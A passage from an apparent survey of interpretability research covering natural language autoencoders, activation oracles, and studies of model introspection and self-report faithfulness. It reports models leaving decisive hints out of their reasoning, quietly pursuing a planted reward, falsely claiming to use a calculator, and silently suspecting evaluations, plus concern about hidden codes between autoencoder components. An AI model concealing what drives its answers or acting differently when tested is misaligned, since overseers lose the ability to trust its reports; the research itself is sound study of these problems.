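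Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are useful tests of his description if he settled on it before looking at them.

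Other cases depend more on what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes a neuron that responds to the letters "iy", to "diy", and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks that such a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. In a preliminary audit of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

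In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the early figure of 1.7% came from much weaker tools, and that the new ones allow a neuron to have offshoots as long as it has one main meaning, so the rise is not a like-for-like comparison. That allowance matters because Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests suggest that a neuron with a clear main meaning could still be hard to predict when it is weakly active.

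Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples look to him like mixtures. He also objects that neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when active alongside one for socks, and neither label would reveal this. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so nobody could examine every combination.

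Cammarata would presumably reply that each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons can mean, as the filled-in words of a crossword limit the remaining ones. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that the labels predict what groups of neurons do. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

### Asking a model about an activation

A neuron's label summarises its behaviour over many texts. To find out what a model represents at one moment, researchers can give a recorded activation to a copy of the model. They replace one token's vector in the copy's prompt with the activation and use the rest of the prompt to ask a question about it, such as what language the original text is in.

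An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training data consist of activations and questions whose answers the researchers already know. They may know an answer because, for example, they instructed the original model to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The method therefore depends on the oracle generalising from these cases to the ones researchers care about, where the answers are unknown.

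Fraser-Taliente's group at Anthropic trained several oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found them unreliable. Rewording a question could move the score by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. One produced a theory about memorable brand names when asked about a response that concerned bypassing electronic locks. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model inferred that the user was Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" without using any information from the activation.

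### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of English takes the place of the list of active features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use three copies of the same language model, which they call the target, the verbaliser and the reconstructor:

1. The target reads a text, and software records its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
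2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a token's vector and writes a description z, consisting of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads z without seeing h or the original text. It has only the layers up to the recorded one, and a final linear step converts its internal state into a predicted activation, R(z).
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to minimise the average of ‖h − R(z)‖² over a large collection of texts.

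The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with z as its input and h as the correct answer. The verbaliser has to use reinforcement learning, because choosing words is not a smooth calculation that training can adjust directly. It writes descriptions, receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to h, and becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that earned high rewards.

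This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two measures to prevent this.

The first is a supervised start. Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, since the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries of what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each of a set of text snippets. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training alone, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. In early experiments without it, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

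The second measure is a penalty on KL divergence. In simplified form, the verbaliser's reward is

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL(V‖V_start)

where V stands for the verbaliser's current token probabilities, V_start for its probabilities after the supervised start, and β for the weight of the penalty. The verbaliser can change how it writes only if the improvement in reconstruction is worth the cost.

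After reinforcement learning, the autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions also became more useful in five tests where the researchers could anticipate what the activation should contain, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. The method requires a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

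### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

A description in ordinary English is easy to edit, so researchers can use it for interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly.

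The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They then rescaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the target's activation at the line break. Adding the difference, rather than inserting the edited reconstruction directly, cancels out errors that occur in both reconstructions.

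With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when made at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. It may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

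### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. In the rabbit example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 verbaliser and compare them with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of those about a particular person or thing, and 24% of those about specific details.

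The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details. This is sensible, but repetition is weak evidence if the same bias affects every description.

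On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims still stayed roughly flat during training, although this difference would lead one to expect it to fall.

### Training on false descriptions

In a 2026 robustness study, researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries that Claude writes for the supervised start. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one version, they ended every summary with the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence took up space in the length-limited descriptions and, because it never changed, gave the reconstructor no information about the activation.

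In another version, they asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished verbalisers' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims. "Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows what the model was computing.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
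| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although more than 99% of the claims the second one produced were implausible. Even with ordinary summaries, training for better reconstruction made the descriptions less accurate.

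One possible reason is that the reconstructor needs only a few true details. Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If the verbaliser always wrote about ships when the text was a recipe and about dogs when it was a contract, the reconstructor could learn which false topic corresponds to which kind of text.

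Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code in which ships always stood for recipes would pass the same tests, because the French version would still be about ships.

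The study was small, covering one fairly old model, using 20,000 documents where Anthropic used 100,000, and limiting descriptions to 150 tokens. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more accurate descriptions while explaining less of the variance (0.61), and its accuracy did not fall during training. The 7.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about larger models. The near-tie between 0.70 and 0.68 still shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because one counterexample is enough to show this.

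### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anyone can check a false claim about the text against the text. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims about what an activation does, which can't be checked this way. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises its role in the computation. In their view, a good reconstruction supports only the identifying part.

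A description might link an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may rely only on the mention of those words. If so, researchers could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a false one, without changing the score. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the result closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

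In an invented example, the activation is (0.60, 0.80). When the description includes the clause about softening bad news, the reconstructor returns (0.64, 0.77), a squared error of 0.0025. When it instead includes a clause about guessing the reader's social class, the reconstructor returns (0.57, 0.82), a squared error of 0.0013. The second description scores better even if the first is the true one.

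The bypass adder is an extreme case. Its output doesn't depend on its hidden units, yet a verbaliser could correctly describe those units as holding 3 and 2, and the reconstructor could recover both values exactly. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network adds the numbers in those units.

The deletion experiment doesn't answer this objection. It covered only claims about the text, so it doesn't show whether true claims about the model's reasoning help reconstruction more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld also point out that false claims close to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the topic rather than truth.

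They acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof. They object partly to the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The announcement does warn that the explanations can be wrong, and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. But a reader who remembers only the subtitle could easily mistake a guess about an activation for the model's own account.

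### How far the interventions answer the criticism

Šekrst and Geld are right about the reconstruction score, but the main findings also rest on separate experiments. They accept that the word "rabbit" in the rhyme experiment picks out a state that affects the ending. The experiment can't show much more than that, because the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may just have made "mouse" more likely in any context.

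A second experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. They then edited the description of one token in that line, replacing references to reward with references to penalty, and added the resulting difference to the activation. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, although the edit included no instruction to choose odd numbers.

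Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer, since changing any of these could have produced the same result. Asking the model which numbers earn the reward could separate some of these possibilities, because a belief about the reward should also affect that answer, whereas a mere tendency to produce even numbers should not. The result is also fragile, because the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

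The wrong-language case is more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, while references to other languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the references began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The descriptions had not mentioned such data, so the researchers had to infer that link themselves, but the descriptions led them to a cause they could confirm without the autoencoder.

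Šekrst and Geld's criticism is strongest when no such confirmation is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of them mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

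The researchers then tried to change the model's suspicion. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure of suspicion, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several of the differences could be due to chance. These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested.

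Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the measure flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone was probably enough to trigger it. A harder test would keep the exam-like format but add convincing evidence that the request comes from a real user. If the measure stayed high, it would be tracking the format.

Šekrst and Geld propose a less demanding check that researchers could use routinely. They would edit a clause about the activation's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that clause no support. If it does, they would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and test whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Until a clause passes both tests, it should appear in a separate field marked as a hypothesis, along with the error rate for claims that people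 can check. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, that would mean warning readers that about three in four specific details were wrong.

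## What models report about their own reasoning and behaviour

Researchers have to train a verbaliser before it can describe an activation, but they can simply ask an ordinary language model how it reached an answer. The model usually replies fluently because its training text contains many examples of people explaining their reasoning. The reply may not describe the model's own computation, and the way to check depends on what the researchers asked.

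| Task | Example question | What researchers compare the reply with |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an answer | How did you get 95? | The traced computation, or the effect of changing the prompt |
| Predicting behaviour | Would you refuse this request? | What the model does when it receives the request |
| Reporting an internal state | Did anyone alter your activations just now? | What the experimenter did to them |

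A model may do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, it could predict its refusals correctly and still give the wrong reasons for them.

### A sum explained the way schools teach it

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had found the answer, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

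An attribution graph of the sum showed two parallel paths instead. One path estimated the size of the total. Features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

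Haiku correctly explained that the model combines the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the graph shows a rough estimate of the total in place of the carried 1 that Haiku described.

The graph comes from a replacement model, so it could also be wrong, but an intervention supports one part of it. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when Haiku completes a citation and has to work out that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

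Haiku misdescribes how it adds because it learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but learned to add by getting sums right. Nothing in its training forced the description to match the method. This one example shows that a model can get the right answer and give a false account of how it did so, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

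Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely than an explanation given afterwards to reflect the computation that produces the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

The traces of Haiku show that its written reasoning is sometimes faithful and sometimes not. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph suggests that it guessed. When a person suggested an answer to a problem of this kind, Haiku adjusted its steps to reach that answer.

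Tracing takes a lot of work, so researchers use planted hints to test many cases at once:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a line such as "Hint: B" added to the question.
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 60 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. The remaining 140 cases show that written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. A high rate is harder to interpret, because a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would score 100%. Researchers should therefore also measure how often the model mentions hints that had no effect.

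In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models left decisive hints out of their reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and describes a more direct test. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-8B questions with hints and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose questions for which the answer would change in about half the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6%, so it missed most of the hints' effects even when asked about them.

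The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, adds that people may not notice when an experimenter secretly swaps the outcome of a choice they just made. These experiments resemble the hint test, because the experimenter changes something outside the person and compares the effect with the person's account. But researchers can also set one of a language model's internal states and then ask the model about it, which psychologists can't do with a person.

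### Predicting one's own answers

A model that can't explain its behaviour might still predict it. Outsiders can also learn to predict a model to some extent if they have enough examples, so the model's predictions need to be compared with those of an outsider with the same information. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and the models did this better than outside models with the same information.

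Suppose model A correctly predicts whether its reply will begin with a vowel for 70 of 100 new prompts. Model B, trained on the same records of A's behaviour, correctly predicts this about A's replies for 50. Model A must be using something that B didn't learn from the records. But A may work out its reply internally and check the first letter. This is called self-simulation, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. The diagonal argument doesn't rule it out, because A isn't set up to contradict its own prediction. Self-simulation would give A privileged access without requiring A to represent anything about its own reasoning.

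The result also depends on the choice of outsider, since a better one might have closed the gap. Song and colleagues (2025) therefore require a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation, a stricter standard that Singh and colleagues also describe. They found that some apparent successes fail this test. In one comparison, which concerned a setting used in sampling tokens, the outsider was a second model that read the same output. If the setting makes text more random, a careful reader might guess it from the text, so a correct report would not show that the model had introspected.

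Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made outside guessing harder by giving models preferences that nobody could infer from common sense. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes. Someone who gives natural light a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −40, for example, would score a flat as

80 × light − 40 × noise

with both attributes scaled from 0 to 1. A flat with light at 0.9 and noise at 0.5 scores 52, and beats one with light at 0.5 and noise at 0.1, which scores 36. The training data contained only such choices, never the weights.

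The researchers then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the untrained models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers also trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations on new people's preferences rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences the models had before any of this training also improved.

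This is good evidence that models can report something the question doesn't reveal. However, the models may have stored a fact such as "this person dislikes noise" while learning to choose, and later recalled it without examining how they make decisions. An outsider who observed enough choices could also estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

### When the text already gives the answer away

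A model can pass some tests about its activations without any access to them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's activations on each sentence lay along a chosen direction and sorted the sentences into two groups by that measure. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model's success seemed to show that it could monitor its activations.

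Singh and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and a larger version. In one variant, the direction separated sentences describing ethical violations from the rest, so the model could have labelled them by their meaning. When they derived the direction from randomly shuffled labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another variant, simple classifiers given only the words' starting vectors predicted the groups at least as well as the model did.

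Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who asked models how far a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France, outweighed their own knowledge. When Google's Gemma-3-27B had to place the strength of its own knowledge in one of three categories, it was right in 48% of cases. A classifier that received only the starting vectors for names such as "France" and "Rome" was right in 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties, such as how common a name is. These results show only that the tests didn't require models to have access to their own activations, so the models may still have it.

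### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the activations while leaving the text the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used it on several versions of Anthropic's Claude:

1. Record the model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the text is in capitals, and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a vector v for that concept.
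2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, add the vector to its activations at one layer, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. Ask the same question without adding anything, to see how often the model reports an injection that didn't happen.

When Lindsey injected a vector for capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly identified injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%.

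The yes-or-no question matters because an injected vector for love could make a model write "I am thinking about love" just by making the word more likely, but it isn't obvious why the vector would make the model answer "yes". The model also reported the injection at the start of its reply, before it could have noticed anything odd in its own text. The experiment therefore shows that an internal change can directly cause a correct report. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents the change as a fact about its own state, and that the rest of the reply may be invented.

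Another experiment tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to report them. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But the model accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey also added the vector for bread to the activations before the word. So the model's account of what it had meant to write depended partly on its earlier activations, and Lindsey could make that account false by changing them.

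### Detecting something unusual

Later studies mostly agree that some models can detect an injection, but disagree about what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the effect in large open models. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

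A model's guesses can still contain some information about the injected concept. In an experiment with nine concepts, researchers added an accurate explanation of how introspection might work to an open model's prompt. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its guesses then carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

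Singh and colleagues questioned whether models detect the injection itself, because in the original design only the trials with an injection were unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injections in these trials too.

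That alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because the only other option was that nothing had happened, which wasn't quite right either. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama still performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. But the reports from these two open models don't show that they can distinguish a change to their activations from strange text.

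Passing this harder test would still not show how a model produces its reports. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation becomes unusually large. The rule could be very accurate, even though it would monitor nothing about the model's state except whether an activation is unusually large.

Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that certain late features make the model answer "no" by default. After an injection, earlier features suppress these late features, which allows the model to answer "yes". Features for familiar names similarly suppress Haiku's default response that it can't answer. The ability to detect injections comes mostly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and removing the model's tendency to refuse requests substantially improved detection. Lindsey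 had also found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. A model may therefore fail to report an injection because of how it learned to answer such questions, not because it lacks the information.

Ferrara's experiments support this distinction. They altered various internal components, not only concept directions, in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives "something changed" a higher score on a randomly chosen altered run than on an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, where chance is 0.5.

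The activations nevertheless contained this information. A simple classifier reading them detected the change in 95.8% of cases in one model and 75% in another. Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence differed between altered and unaltered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

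Ferrara's result doesn't refute the successful replications in larger models, because both the models and the changes were different. It does show that a model may not report information even when a classifier can read it from the activations. Training can teach a model to report such information, but success after training doesn't show that the model could already do so.

### The dispute over privileged access

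If models can learn to report their internal states, they might also interpret themselves better than other models would. Li and colleagues tested this by training several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. As with a natural language autoencoder, each explainer model received a direction from Llama's activations in place of a token's vector. The explainers learned from existing descriptions of thousands of features, and the researchers then tested them on features they hadn't seen and on full activations. If an explainer's vectors had a different number of dimensions from Llama's, a linear step translated between the two models.

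| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Score on new features | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

For new features, another language model scored each description out of 100 for how closely it agreed with the existing description. For full activations, the score was 100 times the correlation between the actual activations and those predicted from the description. Llama-3.1-8B easily beat a model from another family and a much larger one from its own. It also needed less training data. When trained on 0.8% of the features, it reached 71% of its final score on new features, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

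Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues reply that it follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations, while another model first has to learn a translation. They didn't test this argument, but Li and colleagues' results support much of it. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Training the translation in advance, so that the two sets of activations matched, nearly tripled the 70-billion-weight model's score on full activations. Explainers also did better when their activations were more similar to the target's.

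So the advantage seems to come from similar activations, which a close relative can share, rather than from something only the model has. Li and colleagues hypothesized only that a model learns to explain itself more accurately than other models learn to explain it, and this held except for close relatives. Singh and colleagues use "introspection" in a stronger sense, for a process that represents the model's own states, and a better score can't establish that such a process exists. Li and colleagues' claim may be enough for someone who wants accurate descriptions that are easy to obtain.

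The argument about translation applies less well to two other tasks, in which Qwen3-8B was the target. In one, the explainer had to predict the effect of replacing one of the target's activations. Qwen3-8B's predictions were completely correct in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the other, which used planted hints, the explainer had to predict how the target would answer without the hint. The gap was much larger here, at 83.4% to 58.1%, even though the explainer read only text and had no activations to translate. Self-simulation is a natural explanation, because a copy of Qwen3-8B can work out its own answer with and without the hint, while Llama-3.1-8B would tend to work out its own answer instead of the target's. This would give Qwen3-8B a real advantage, but it would not be evidence that the model observes its own reasoning.

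### Explanations that change with the behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, leaving the explanations in its training data out of date. Suppose a model originally answers A when the prompt contains the hint "A" and B without it. It is therefore trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During training, however, it stops following the hint and answers B in both cases. If the model has memorised those explanations, it will still say that its answer would change, but if its explanations depend on its current behaviour, it will say that the answer would stay the same.

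Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, compared these possibilities in Qwen3-8B. They used training examples based on the original model's behaviour and minimised

explanation error + λ × KL(original answers‖current answers)

The second term discouraged changes to the model's ordinary answers, though some still changed. The researchers tested the explanations on new prompts where the original and current behaviour would require different explanations. The explanation matched the current behaviour in 79% of these cases for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements of people in stories, and 63% for refusals. The figure for refusals is only moderately above 50%, perhaps because it is harder to predict whether a free-form reply counts as a refusal than to predict a single-word answer.

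The effect depended on the second term. With λ at zero, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations have to remain mostly true of the model as it changes. Explanations based on a model from another family could also work if that model behaved similarly. But tests with different learning rates didn't fully fit this account, so agreement between the model's behaviour and the training explanations may not be the only condition.

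Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many layers and tokens, and measured how each replacement affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected, because the request for an explanation contains the original question and the researchers changed the activations on that shared text. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the second term, so the shared text can't account for all of the 0.89 correlation.

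These experiments rule out simple memorisation of the training explanations and suggest that the model's answers and explanations share some computation. Guo and colleagues claim only that the explanations match the model's behaviour, not that the model is aware of its own reasoning. Self-simulation could produce the same result, because a model that works out its current answer will automatically keep up with changes in its behaviour.

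### A test for shared computation

All these methods need an independent way to check what a model reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to identify accurate self-reports without reading them. They reasoned that a report is more likely to arise from the process it describes if the model uses the same components to make a decision and to report on it.

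They repeated the experiment on open models, using the preferences of imaginary people. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report its preferences accurately without any training on reports, but long after it had learned to act on them.

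The information about preferences had also moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this allowed the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use this information. A test on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. The model never learned to report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but its reports became much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

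For the main test, Atkinson and colleagues added a small trainable component to each of the two versions of Qwen3-32B and taught both the preferences of one new person. They repeated this for other people until they had 32 pairs in which both models made good choices but only one produced accurate reports. They then estimated how much each part of the added component contributed to a model's choices and how much to its reports, and compared the two sets of estimates by cosine similarity.

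The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but peaked at layer 49 in the others.

A difference between averages doesn't mean the test can reliably classify a single model. Also, every accurate model came from the version with 3,000 training steps and every inaccurate one from the version with 1,000, so the similarity could reflect some other effect of longer training. To separate accuracy from training length, researchers would need accurate and inaccurate models built from the same version. They would also need to try the test on reports about ordinary reasoning, which seldom depends on only five weights.

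## Whether knowing the mechanism improves prediction

A correct account of a model's mechanism should help people predict what the model will do in cases they haven't seen. Researchers can test this without knowing the true mechanism, by comparing predictions made with and without the account. Having the account eliminates between none and about a third of the predictor's errors, depending heavily on what the predictor could already work out from the model's behaviour.

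### Measuring what an explanation adds

A person or another language model first sees an input x, the target model's answer y and a changed input x′, and predicts the target's answer to x′. The predictor then sees an explanation e of the original answer and predicts again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′), so only e differs. Researchers then run the target on x′ and compare both predictions with its actual answer.

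Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with e − accuracy without e) ÷ (1 − accuracy without e)

Suppose a predictor studies some of a loan model's past decisions and correctly predicts 70 of 100 new ones. It then reads an explanation saying that the model rejects anyone whose debts exceed half their income. Using this explanation, it corrects 15 of its 30 errors but spoils 6 correct predictions, leaving 79 correct. The improvement is 9 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. An explanation that led the predictor to correct 6 errors and spoil 6 correct predictions would have a gain of zero, even though it changed 12 predictions.

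### Explanations that models write themselves

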